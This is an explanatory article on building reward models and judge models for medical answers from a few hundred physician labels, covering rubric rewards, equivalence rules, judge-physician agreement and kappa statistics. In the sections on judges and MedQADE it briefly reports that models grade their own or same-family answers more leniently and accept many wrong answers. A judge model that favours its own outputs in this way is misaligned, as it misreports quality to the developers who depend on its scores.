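# Training reward models for medical question answering on small sets of expert correctness labels

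## How expert labels become a reward for medical answers

A reward model is trained to score responses. Developers use its scores either to select the best of several answers or to train the language model that writes them, making high-scoring answers more likely. That language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts instead of copying examples. For medical questions, someone has to know which answers are right. In one common arrangement, a few physicians mark a few hundred responses as correct or incorrect.

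Developers can also train a policy directly on human feedback, without a reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the advantages of adding one: developers can fit it with ordinary supervised learning, evaluate it on its own, and use it to score responses that no person has labelled. With only a few hundred labels, the last advantage matters most, because training uses far more responses than physicians could read. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew 16 responses to each question and used a set of 20,000 medical prompts, which comes to 320,000 responses in a single pass.

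### From a question to a trained policy

Suppose a question asks which drug a patient with diabetes should take for high blood pressure. The policy samples each word at random from its learned probabilities, so it can give different responses to the same question. One response recommends an ACE inhibitor, another recommends an ARB (a different type of blood-pressure drug), and a third recommends taking both together, which physicians advise against. An expert gives the first two responses a correctness label of 1 and the third a label of 0.

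The developers then fit the reward model, usually by training an existing language model to score a response y to a question x. The score r(x, y) should be high where the expert wrote 1 and low where the expert wrote 0. If the fit is good, they can read r(x, y) as the estimated probability that the expert would mark the response correct. The hard part is making this hold for questions outside the labelled set, which are the only ones where the reward model is useful.

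Selection, the simpler use of the scores, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy answers a new question several times, and the user sees the response with the highest score. Training uses the scores to change the policy. In the set-up of Gunjal and colleagues, a second model scores the 16 responses to each question. A group-relative algorithm then compares the responses to the same question with each other and adjusts the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The updated policy answers the next batch of questions, and the process repeats.

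Errors in the expert labels can affect the model trained on the resulting rewards. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) compares two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whose training differed only in the labels used for the rewards. Late in training, the copy trained with the benchmark's original labels averaged 38.4% accuracy on 50 physician-labelled test items, while the copy trained with recomputed labels averaged 51.9%. The published confidence intervals, about 1.5 points either way, cannot account for the chance involved in which 50 questions were in the test, so the true gap could be a good deal smaller or larger than 13.5 points.

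A verifier is any program or model that classifies a response as correct or incorrect, usually by comparing it with a reference answer, the answer recorded as correct for that question. A reward model gives a score and may need only the question and the response. A reward model with a cut-off score can be used as a verifier, and a verifier's output can serve as the reward. Many projects use a general-purpose language model with written instructions for either role, and the literature calls such a model a judge.

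### Why a program can grade multiple choice but not free text

A program can grade a multiple-choice examination without a physician, because the answer key holds one letter per question and the program only has to find that letter in the response. In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that models were losing marks for right answers in an unexpected format. They wrote a grading function that accepts the letter, the exact text of the option or both, ignores capitalization and punctuation, and tries to allow for negation. Automatic grading works here because the acceptable answers form a short list known in advance.

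Free text comes with no such list. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing but share no words, while "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" differ by one character but call for different treatment. A program that counts shared words gets both pairs wrong. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) tries to fix this by rewarding a response for sharing concept identifiers with the reference answer. The identifiers come from UMLS, a controlled medical vocabulary. In a test on one small model, this part of the reward added 3 points of exact-match accuracy, which the paper attributes to catching substituted terms that a judge model had missed. But concept overlap can miss negation, since "take both drugs" and "never take both drugs" contain the same concepts.

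Most projects therefore use a judge for the comparison. *Med-U1* (2025) fits the correctness reward to the type of task, which can be multiple choice, numeric values or open text. *CURE-Med* (2026) keeps exact matching for closed questions and uses GPT-4.1 to assess clinical equivalence for open ones. *RSIMed* (2026) considers exact matching alone too strict for clinical answers and bases more than half of the reward on graded judgments. Exact matching still carries a weight of 0.20, so a correct answer that is worded differently loses a fifth of the reward.

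Judge models also make mistakes, and finding them takes medical knowledge. Warner and colleagues observed some newer judges overriding poor reference answers with their own knowledge, and considered this both a benefit and a problem. Expert labels are therefore still needed to check the judge, even in projects where no expert marks the responses used in training.

### Correctness labels, preferences and rubrics

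Instead of labeling a response 1 or 0, experts can also state which of two responses they prefer. If two responses to the blood-pressure question both recommend an ACE inhibitor, a physician may prefer the one that also mentions blood tests for kidney function. The same physician might prefer a vague response to one that recommends both drugs at once, although neither answers the question correctly. Preferences rank responses but don't show whether any of them is correct. According to Gunjal and colleagues, reward models built on preferences also need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

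A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. The blood-pressure example comes from Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, a set of real patient questions from an online clinic. Their physicians broke reference answers into single statements and sorted these into ones that a response must contain and ones that are nice to have. For this question the essential statement is that treatment includes an ACE inhibitor or an ARB but not both, and two optional statements name further drugs that go with each. Gunjal and colleagues turn such a list into a reward with the formula

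r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. They give an essential criterion a weight of 1.0 and an optional one 0.3. On those weights a response that meets only the essential statement scores 1.0/1.6, or about 0.63. A response that recommends both drugs together but gets the optional statements right scores 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38. A correctness label would give the two responses 1 and 0. With a single criterion the formula reduces to a correctness check, so a correctness label amounts to a rubric of one item.

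Several papers argue that medical answers should be graded on more than one criterion. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that an open-ended answer may be partly correct, incomplete, or mostly right with one dangerous error. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) argues that answer matching misses much of clinical skill, such as communication and treatment planning, and has clinical experts weight each criterion from −10 to 10. *MedUPS* (2026) replaces the single check with four criteria (correct, specific, grounded in the case, complete) and gives correctness 6 of the 14 points. In principle, a wrong answer could still get the other 8, and the paper did not test how sensitive its models are to the weights.

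The evidence for rubrics is decent but not conclusive. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% over a judge that simply rates responses from 1 to 10. In one comparison with a judge that also sees a reference answer, rubrics scored 35.9% and the ratings 31.7%. But HealthBench, the benchmark in both cases, itself uses physician-written rubrics to score responses, and both comparisons were with ratings on a ten-point scale, not experts' correctness labels. The objection to correctness labels is strongest for long advice to patients. When a question has one short answer, such as a diagnosis or a drug, a correctness label loses little information and requires only a single mark from the expert.

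### Fitting, tuning and testing

A team with a few hundred labels can fit a reward model to them. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model on 93 physician-scored responses from two diagnostic cases. The model's agreement with physicians on other cases rose from 46% to 61%. The physicians scored each response on a 19-point rubric, which gives more information than a correct-or-incorrect label, so 93 correctness labels would probably have improved agreement less.

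The team may instead leave an existing judge's weights alone and tune its prompt or its threshold, the score above which a response counts as correct. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of clinical second opinions, calibrated its judge to physicians by varying only some optional instructions in the prompt. Such tuning can make a judge stricter or more lenient without making it better at telling good responses from bad, as *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed on the *MedExpert* dataset (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026). The dataset holds 540 responses, five models' answers to each of 108 clinician-written questions on young adult mental health and prenatal care, with experts' annotations of errors and omissions. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues added clinician-annotated examples and more detailed instructions to the prompt of one judge, GPT-5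 Mini, which then flagged 82% of the incomplete responses instead of 52%. Yet the probability that it ranked a complete response above an incomplete one rose only from 0.55 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. Buckley and colleagues also tried prompt tuning on the labels that had worked well for fitting, and got better results on some tasks and worse on others.

Expert labels can also test a verifier built by other means. *MedConsultBench* (2026) sets aside 200 instances for this purpose; two clinicians label each one independently and a third settles their disagreements. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, used 125 expert-labelled samples, including all 55 on which its candidate judges had disagreed. A test set needs enough incorrect responses to show whether a verifier catches errors. In the data that *MAM-AI* (2026) used to compare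 five judges, physicians had marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but miss every unmet criterion.

Fitting, setting a threshold and testing call for different labels. Fitting needs the most labels, spread over many questions and including many incorrect responses, but it tolerates some random mistakes because the fit averages over the whole set. A smaller set is enough to set a threshold, which is a single number, provided the labeled responses resemble those the judge will grade in use. Testing needs the most accurate labels, since a wrong label can count a correct verdict as an error or hide a real error by the verifier. The test labels must also not have been used for fitting or tuning.

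### Why the sets are small

Marking responses is slow, though perhaps less slow than expected. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) paid six physicians $25 an hour to rate three answers to each of 100 patient questions. A physician took 239 seconds on average to rate a whole answer for correctness, relevance and disclosure of risks, and 460 seconds to rate it sentence by sentence. At the faster pace, one physician could rate 300 answers in about 20 hours, for about $500.

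Reference answers cost far more. Manes and colleagues report spending roughly 400 hours and $26,000 on 201 answers for K-QA, or about two hours each. The physicians had time to consult the medical literature, and another physician reviewed the result. Splitting the answers into statements and sorting them took about 50 more hours.

The need for specialists narrows the pool further. MedExpert needed experts in each of its two fields. Bologna and colleagues hired six physicians through a freelance platform to rate primary-care questions that ranged from neurology to reproductive health. The physicians came from general medicine, internal medicine, pathology, radiology and surgery, so a label could be expert only in a loose sense, as when a pathologist rates an answer about pregnancy.

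Published expert-labelled sets contain hundreds or low thousands of examples. *MedVAL-Bench* has 840 model outputs assessed by 12 physicians, and the earlier sets that Bologna and colleagues list range from 100 to 2,479 question-answer pairs. A hospital or university group can pay for and organise the labelling of roughly a few hundred examples, but a large company can go well beyond this. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for the company, which works with a network of over 260 physicians.

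### A running example

The calculations from here on use an example with invented numbers. A hospital team has 100 free-text questions, each with a reference answer. Its policy answers every question three times, which gives 300 responses. Two physicians read all of them without seeing each other's marks. They follow an equivalence rule, under which they accept a response that states the reference answer in other words. Each physician marks 240 responses correct and 60 incorrect, and they agree on 270.

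| | Second physician: correct | Second physician: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: correct | 225 | 15 | 240 |
| First physician: incorrect | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 240 | 60 | 300 |

The two physicians disagree on 30 responses. Because both accept the same number overall, each accepts 15 that the other rejects. It is not unusual for 80% of the responses in a set to be correct; the figure is 87% in the data behind *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), a study of reward models. But this leaves few incorrect responses. The physicians jointly reject only 45, so a reward model has little beyond those 45 and the 30 disputed responses from which to learn what a wrong answer looks like.

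## What a correct-or-incorrect label records

For each of the 600 marks in the running example, a physician reads the question, the reference answer and the response, finds the response's final claim, decides whether that claim means the same as the reference answer, and marks 1 or 0. Two physicians can differ at any of these steps, and the mark does not record where.

### From reading to marking

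The question comes first because it determines what the words in the response mean. "MS" means mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, in an answer to a question about a heart murmur, but multiple sclerosis in an answer to one about numbness and blurred vision. Some automated judges are not given the question. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave the judge only the response and the reference answer. Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) did the same for one of the scores in *BANTMEDQA*, a benchmark of patients' questions from Bangladesh. This works only if both texts are clear without the question.

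Next the physician has to find the final claim. A long response may discuss four diseases before giving one as the answer, and only that one counts. Hedging makes the final claim harder to identify. Most readers would take "most likely gout, although a joint infection is possible" as an answer of gout, but "gout or a joint infection" gives no single answer. Unless the written instructions cover such lists, two careful physicians may well mark them differently.

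Some projects avoid the problem by fixing where the answer goes. *MedUPS* has the model put its answer between two markers and grades only the text between them. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences with a single gap and tells the models to supply only the missing word or short term. Its benchmark, MedQADE, therefore tests little besides the comparison of meanings. MedQADE also includes written marking rules and worked examples, which make it a good guide to the borderline cases.

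### Borderline pairs

Synonyms are easy to grade. The German rules accept "phylloquinone" where the reference answer is vitamin K. Phylloquinone is vitamin K1, one of several forms, so it is slightly narrower than the reference, but graders would still mark it correct in answer to a question about blood clotting.

Brand names need more care. "Tylenol" is a brand of acetaminophen, so a physician can easily accept it as the same answer. "Augmentin" contains amoxicillin and clavulanic acid, which extends the range of bacteria the drug can treat. If the reference answer is amoxicillin and the question depends on that difference, a physician who knows the product will probably mark "Augmentin" 0, but a program that matches brand names to main ingredients would accept it.

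Most of the difficulty comes from answers that are broader or narrower than the reference. The German rules reject "fat-soluble vitamins" for vitamin K and "gland in the abdominal cavity" for pancreas. They also reject blood group "0" (German usage for group O) as the universal donor, because the answer has to include "negative". *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how details about a patient's religion or sexual orientation affect model answers, has looser rules. Under its instructions, the judge should accept "third-generation cephalosporin" when the reference answer is ceftriaxone. That class of antibiotics includes ceftriaxone but also ceftazidime, which is much weaker against the most common cause of bacterial pneumonia. The answer would probably fail under the German rules, which count a missing necessary detail as an error. The same response can therefore get a 1 in one project and a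 0 in another, even when both annotators follow their instructions exactly.

Answers that are more specific than the reference answer are usually marked correct. The German rules count "pancreatic islets of Langerhans" as correct for the organ that produces insulin, and they accept more specific terms in general if these are medically correct. The requirement of medical correctness matters more for diagnoses than for anatomy. Suppose the reference answer is pneumonia and the response is "pneumococcal pneumonia", but the question gives no test result that identifies the bacterium. One physician may accept the response because it is a kind of pneumonia, and another may reject it because nobody could identify the bacterium from the case.

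Besides allowing other wordings, an equivalence rule should therefore specify at least how broad an answer may be and how the physician should treat extra detail that the question does not support. A few worked examples from the team's own questions probably help more than a longer definition, because the acceptable breadth depends on the question.

### How well models match meanings

Chen and colleagues tested the comparison when they trained the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 in December 2024. They used GPT-4o as the verifier to collect examples of successful reasoning in the first stage and to supply the reward in the second. They checked a sample of 200 verdicts by hand and found that GPT-4o was right in 96.5% of first-stage cases and 94.5% of second-stage cases. Exact text matching, which searched the response for the wording of the reference answer, was right in 70.5% and 74.5%. These figures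 do not separate wrongly accepted responses from wrongly rejected ones.

Chen and colleagues started from multiple-choice examinations, discarded questions with several correct answers, and had GPT-4o remove others that might not have a unique answer. Matching answers is easier on these filtered questions than it would be on questions taken directly from a clinic.

Later checks on short answers gave similar results. In *Verification Mirage*, a study of models that answer questions about medical images, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a text-only judge compare each answer with the reference answer. The judge accepted clear synonyms and gave no partial credit. An expert who could not see the judge's verdicts then marked 100 answers, 20 from each of five datasets, and agreed with the judge on 98. With a sample of that size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 93% to 99%.

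Medical training may not be necessary for this kind of check. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), also a study of medical image questions, a non-expert author marked 200 free-form answers and agreed with the judge on 96.5% of them. No clinician reviewed the labels. Someone who can't diagnose from an X-ray can still tell, with a dictionary if necessary, that "fluid around the lung" and "pleural effusion" mean the same thing. High agreement is therefore evidence that the judge can recognize equivalent answers, but not evidence of medical judgment.

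For 3,040 questions in the German benchmark, none of the five answering models reproduced the reference answer word for word. Physicians still marked 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to those questions as correct. A reward that required identical wording would have given those correct answers a score of 0.

Agreement drops when the answers leave more room for interpretation. Under the looser rule in *Calibrated?*, a clinician agreed with the judge on 89% of responses. In MedUPS, the correct answer is the next step in a patient's care, such as a test or a treatment. Other judges agreed with the main judge on only 77% to 85% of 500 responses there, although all of them had identical instructions. GPT-5.6 rejected 75 responses that the main judge accepted and accepted 29 that the main judge rejected. Using GPT-5.6 as the judge therefore lowered the measured accuracy of the model being tested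 from 67.2% to 58.0%.

One option is to leave such questions out. *MExAS* (2026), a test of exhaustive search through documents, kept only clinical texts whose answer was a diagnosis, a cause or an organism. It dropped those about management, treatment or drugs as too open-ended, which removed 3,697 of 8,828 texts (42%). A hospital team that did the same would get cleaner labels, but its reward model would learn nothing about treatment decisions, where the team may most want help.

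### Matching the reference and being medically right

So far the physician has been judging whether the response matches the reference answer. The physician could also judge whether it is medically correct. These two judgments usually agree, but not always, and a single label does not show which one the physician made.

| Reference answer | Response | Matches the reference? | Medically right? |
|---|---|---|---|
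| Methotrexate (for rheumatoid arthritis) | Methotrexate, 15 mg every day | Yes, the drug is the same | No, the dose is weekly, and taking it daily can kill |
| Influenza | Influenza; give the child aspirin for the fever | Yes, the diagnosis is the same | No, aspirin can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children with influenza |
| ACE inhibitor (for high blood pressure with diabetes) | ARB | No, it is a different type of drug | Yes, either is acceptable |
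| Risk score of 4, where the correct total is 5 | 4 | Yes | No, the reference answer is wrong |

Each response in the first two rows gives the right answer but adds something harmful. A judge that checks only for the recorded drug or diagnosis accepts both. Under the German rules, both are incorrect, because a medical error or a potentially dangerous statement makes an answer incorrect even if part of it is right. Bologna and colleagues get the same result by rating each sentence and counting the whole answer as incorrect if any sentence is.

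Valid alternatives, as in the third row, may be the most common problem in questions about treatment and tests. One MedUPS question asks for the next diagnostic step for a painless lump at the knee. The model proposed an MRI, and the judge marked it wrong because the published case report recorded an X-ray and an ultrasound at that point. The patient later had an MRI.

*MedUPS* sorts all the failures of its best model by cause. The model failed on about 164 of 500 questions, but only about 10 of those failures, or 2% of all questions, counted as clinical errors. None of the failures on questions about what to do next were counted as clinical errors, and roughly three quarters of them were disagreements over which of several defensible steps came first. The true number of clinical errors is probably higher, because another language model did the sorting with instructions not to call a failure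 clinical when in doubt, and no clinician checked the results. Even if the number were several times higher, most of the failures would still reflect what one hospital happened to do first.

Reference answers can also be wrong, as in the last row. An automated audit of MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation problems, flagged 26.6% of the test answers as likely errors, according to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. A language model wrote the 400 reference answers in *ClinicalBench* (2026), which asks questions about hospital records, and 54 corrections were made to the worst errors after a pilot review. A physician who only compares an answer with the reference will pass such errors on to the reward model.

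High agreement on matching answers to a reference is weak evidence that a judge can assess medical correctness. *Verification Mirage* reports results on both. The 98% agreement was for a judge that could see the reference answer. In the main experiment, six small open models had to check their own answers against the image, without a reference answer. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the incorrect answers, and about half of all their verdicts were wrong. After Jin and colleagues adjusted for each verifier's general leniency, each model was also more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of another model. Larger models would very likely do better, especially on text, but the gap between the matching and verification results is so wide that a team should not cite a matching check as proof that its judge can assess medical correctness.

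Some projects explicitly ask the judge whether an answer is medically correct. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) argues that an open-ended question may have correct answers that are not in the answer key, so the judge needs extensive medical knowledge. Its judge reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect) of 0.649 with medical experts, compared with 0.959 for the answer-matching judge in *Verification Mirage*. The comparison is loose because the questions, languages and judges all differ, but the gap is consistent with medical correctness being harder to judge than a match with the answer key.

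In the running example, some of the 30 disagreements could arise because one physician stuck to the reference answer while the other accepted a sound alternative. The simplest remedy is to have physicians mark separately whether a response matches the reference answer and whether it is right, which takes only a few more seconds once they have read the response. Where the two marks differ, either the reference answer needs correcting or the response contains something dangerous.

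### Ten physicians and nine models on the same answers

MedQADE's labels record physicians' own medical judgments. The physicians saw the original flashcard answer, but under the rules it was only for orientation and not an answer key. The benchmark has 3,800 German questions from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Five models answered each question, giving 19,000 answers. For most of the questions, no model had reproduced the flashcard answer exactly, so the set is harder than a random sample would be.

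Ten physicians marked the answers, without discussing cases or practising together first. All ten marked the answers to 200 core questions. Two marked each of the other answers, and the tenth physician marked any that those two left unsettled, which was 2,770 of 18,000 (15%). Of the 19,000 answers, 374 still had no majority.

Nine models then marked the same answers under the same rules. On the core questions, a physician agreed with the majority of the other nine physicians on 88.3% of answers on average. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the majority of all ten physicians on 87.8%, GPT-5.4 Mini on 84.5%, and the weakest model, Gemma 3 4B, on 69.2%. Combining the votes of the best set of five models was no better than using Gemini 3 Flash alone. For short answers, a good model can therefore agree with the majority about as often as a typical physician does. These results don't show that the model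 and the physicians make the same mistakes, or that the agreement would hold for a page of advice.

Philipp and colleagues compared each model's marks on its own answers with the marks that models from other families gave the same answers. Four of the five answering models marked their own answers more leniently, by 8 to 16 percentage points, and only Qwen3-4B was stricter. Most models were also more lenient towards others from the same family. A team that trains a policy with a judge from the policy's own family may therefore reward wrong answers that another judge would have caught.

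The second concerns abstention. Annotators could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and physicians abstained more often as questions became harder. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. Their uncertain verdicts look the same as their confident ones, so nobody can use abstentions to decide which answers a physician should check.

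The physicians in the running example cannot abstain. A cardiologist among them would still have to mark an answer about a skin disease 1 or 0, and a guess would count as much as a confident mark. With an abstain option, the team would lose some labels, probably the least reliable ones.

### What the label leaves out

If the physician follows the equivalence rule and the reference answer is correct, a label of 1 means that the response's final answer is equivalent to an accepted one, but not that the model reached it by sound reasoning. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, cites a study in which accuracy on US medical licensing exam questions fell from 62.3% to 51.9% when explanations were required. To study such cases, *Mind the Rarities* (2026), which deals with rare skin diseases, has a model write flawed versions of correct diagnostic reasoning. Each flawed version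 contains three or four subtle logical errors, is nearly the same length as the original and ends in the same correct diagnosis. Both versions would be labeled 1, so training on these labels would reward a policy equally for producing either.

For *MedPRMBench* (2026), medical professionals look for these errors by going through the reasoning step by step, marking the erroneous steps and writing corrections. Three language models then vote on the corrections, and each correction is adopted only if at least two support it. This takes far more work than marking an answer correct or incorrect, and it is unclear whom to trust when the models outvote the physician.

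Whether a label of 1 means an answer is complete depends on the labeling rule. Ahmed and colleagues had physicians label one another's reference answers 1 to approve or 0 to reject. The wording did not matter, but a clinically incomplete answer got a 0. Jin and colleagues' matching rule only requires an answer to mean the same as the reference, so if the reference leaves out a necessary follow-up test, a response that also leaves it out still gets a 1.

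A correct-or-incorrect label does not record how serious an error is. ClinicalBench rates its audited records as safe, a minor concern or harmful. Of the 31 records in its category for changes over time, 5 were safe, 23 raised a minor concern and 3 were harmful. If any concern counted as an error, a binary label would mark 26 of them incorrect, and a reward model would learn to penalize a slightly wrong date as much as a harmful mistake.

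The physician judged the response against the question as written, so the label also does not record whether the answer suits the patient who eventually reads it. "ACE inhibitor" can be a correct response to an examination question about diabetes and high blood pressure, yet dangerous advice for a pregnant woman with both conditions, because these drugs can harm the fetus.

The label also doesn't record how confidently the model answered. "This is certainly gout" and "this is probably gout, but test the joint fluid to rule out infection" both get a 1 if the reference answer is gout. *MedConsultBench* separately scores whether the model's confidence is suitable, as 0, 0.5 or 1. It scores three other aspects of the reasoning in the same way: whether the model used the findings that support the diagnosis, whether it used the findings that count against other diagnoses, and whether the timeline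 and causes make medical sense.

### One mark, a scale or several criteria

A binary label leaves out a lot, but it is quick to give, forces a decision, and can be turned into a reward without further choices about weights. HuatuoGPT-o1 shows that such a reward can work. Its policy received 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an incorrect one and 0 for a response that skipped the required reasoning, apart from a standard penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Training on this reward raised the smaller version's average score on medical benchmarks from 59.8% to 63.9%, and the larger version's from 71.0% to 73.4%. Most of those benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions scored only on the final answer, which favoured a reward based only on final answers.

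A graded scale helps with answers that are partly right. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators judged whether quotations supported clinical claims fully, partially or not at all. They disagreed on 6 of 70 pairs, and in 5 of those they were only one level apart. With a binary label, an annotator has to call each partial case correct or incorrect, so a small difference of opinion looks like a flat contradiction. However, merging "partially" with either neighbour would have reduced the disagreements from 6 to 4 or 3, so the binary version looks more reliable partly because it records less detail.

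Rating scales also allow a judge model to score answers systematically too high. Ahmed and colleagues had physicians and a judge model rate answers on the same five-point scale against the same kind of reference answer. For questions in standard Bangla, the judge scored all eight tested models higher than the physicians did, giving GPT-5-Mini an average of 80.2% compared with the physicians' 57.6%. Across 600 responses, the rank correlation between judge and physicians was 0.53, which is high enough to tell strong models from weak ones but not much help in ranking two similar answers. Ahmed and colleagues believe the judge overrates fluent answers with gaps in them, so using such a judge as a reward could favour those answers.

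Several yes-or-no criteria may be the better compromise, since each one can still be a clear decision. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), trained annotators and a judge marked 3,864 rubric items and agreed on 95.4%. All the responses came from one model, so the figure might not hold for others. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement between judges and experts from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Agreement was generally higher on narrow tasks with well-defined criteria, reaching 89% for checks of single facts in hospital summaries, against 73% for ratings of mental-health counselling. These results support narrow questions more than they support binary labels for whole responses. "Is this answer correct?" may not be as narrow a question as "Does the summary give the right drug?"

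There is still no direct comparison of simple and graded rewards. Chen and colleagues trained only with their simple reward. MedUPS trained with a graded reward on four criteria and raised its largest model's accuracy from 55.2% to 66.7%, but it did not train the same model with a binary reward. It used a binary judge for the final evaluation, where a single accuracy figure is easier to read. Neither result shows which labels a team should buy if it can afford only a few hundred.

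A binary label loses little when a question has one short answer, and the time it saves can be spent on more questions. For treatment and management questions, the team in the running example would do better to have physicians mark three things about each response: whether it matches the reference answer, whether it is medically right, and whether any part of it could harm the patient. The team can combine the three marks into one reward later, but if it collects only a single mark, the physicians would have to reread every response to recover all three.

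## How agreement is measured and how far physicians agree

The simplest check on a set of labels is to have two physicians label the same responses and compute raw agreement, the share of responses to which both give the same label. In the running example, both physicians accept 225 of the 300 responses and both reject 45, so they agree on 270, a raw agreement of 0.90. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because two people who accept most responses will often agree even if neither reads the responses.

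### Cohen's kappa and prevalence

Suppose each physician accepted 80% of the responses at random. Both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with this figure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the running example, this gives (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. Random marking would produce 96 disagreements among the 300 responses, and the physicians had 30, which is 69% fewer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance rate, and a negative value means agreement below that rate.

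Chance agreement, and therefore kappa, depends on how many responses the physicians accept. In both cases below, the physicians still disagree on 30 responses, 15 in each direction, so raw agreement remains 90%. If each physician accepts half of the responses, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each accepts 95%, chance agreement is 0.905, slightly more than the observed 0.90, and kappa falls to about −0.05.

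Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once one of two labels makes up more than 60% of the set, and a different statistic is then more suitable. Many sets of medical answers exceed that share.

For a team that wants to train a reward model, though, the low kappa at 95% raw agreement is a valid warning. Each physician rejects 15 responses, with no overlap, so they disagree on all 30 responses that either of them marks as wrong. Kappa reflects this pattern, which raw agreement hides. But the team can't tell from kappa whether its physicians judge badly or the set contains too few wrong answers to test them.

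In the running example, the second physician accepts 225 (94%) of the 240 responses that the first accepts, and rejects 45 (75%) of the 60 that the first rejects. These two percentages are more useful than any single agreement coefficient, and anyone can calculate them if the team publishes the counts for all four combinations of the physicians' labels.

### Other ways to correct for chance

Several statistics keep the form of Cohen's formula but calculate chance agreement differently.

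Randolph's kappa assumes that a guessing physician picks each label equally often. With two labels, chance agreement is always 0.50, so 90% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.80. Some papers call the two-label version PABAK, for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. This version equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information about whether the physicians find the same errors. Randolph's kappa also depends on the number of labels available. If the form had a third option that nobody used, the same 90% agreement would give 0.85.

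Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of responses that the physicians accept. This can't exceed 0.50, and it shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Gwet objects that the chance term in Cohen's kappa can take any value from 0 to 1, although it should never exceed 0.5. In the running example, AC1's chance term is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.85.

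Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales, which is useful when several physicians each label only part of a set. It calculates chance agreement from all the labels pooled. For two physicians who accept the same number of responses, alpha is nearly identical to Cohen's kappa (0.69 in the running example), so it does not remove kappa's sensitivity to prevalence.

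| Share each physician accepts | Both accept | Both reject | Disagree | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Randolph's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 135 | 135 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 225 | 45 | 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 255 | 15 | 30 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 270 | 0 | 30 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

AC1 is highest in the last row, where the physicians never reject the same response. On a set where most responses get the same label, AC1 can be high even if the labels contain no medical judgment. Two physicians who each accepted a random 95% of the responses without reading them would agree about 90.5% of the time. Their AC1 would be about 0.90, while Randolph's kappa would be 0.81 and Cohen's kappa would be 0.

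Some medical projects have nevertheless moved to AC1. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports it because the researchers consider kappa and alpha unreliable on highly skewed labels. Three annotators with medical expertise checked 30 questions. On whether the recorded answer was accurate, pairs of annotators agreed 77.8% of the time and AC1 was 0.67. The concern about skew is reasonable, but replacing one coefficient with another hides the fact that the set has few errors. Publishing the counts next to the coefficient would address that problem better.

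### What "substantial" means

Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually with the scale from Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended the scale as a useful guideline. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) instead treats 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement and adds in a footnote that many texts require at least 0.80. The running example's 0.69 is above the first cut-off but below the second.

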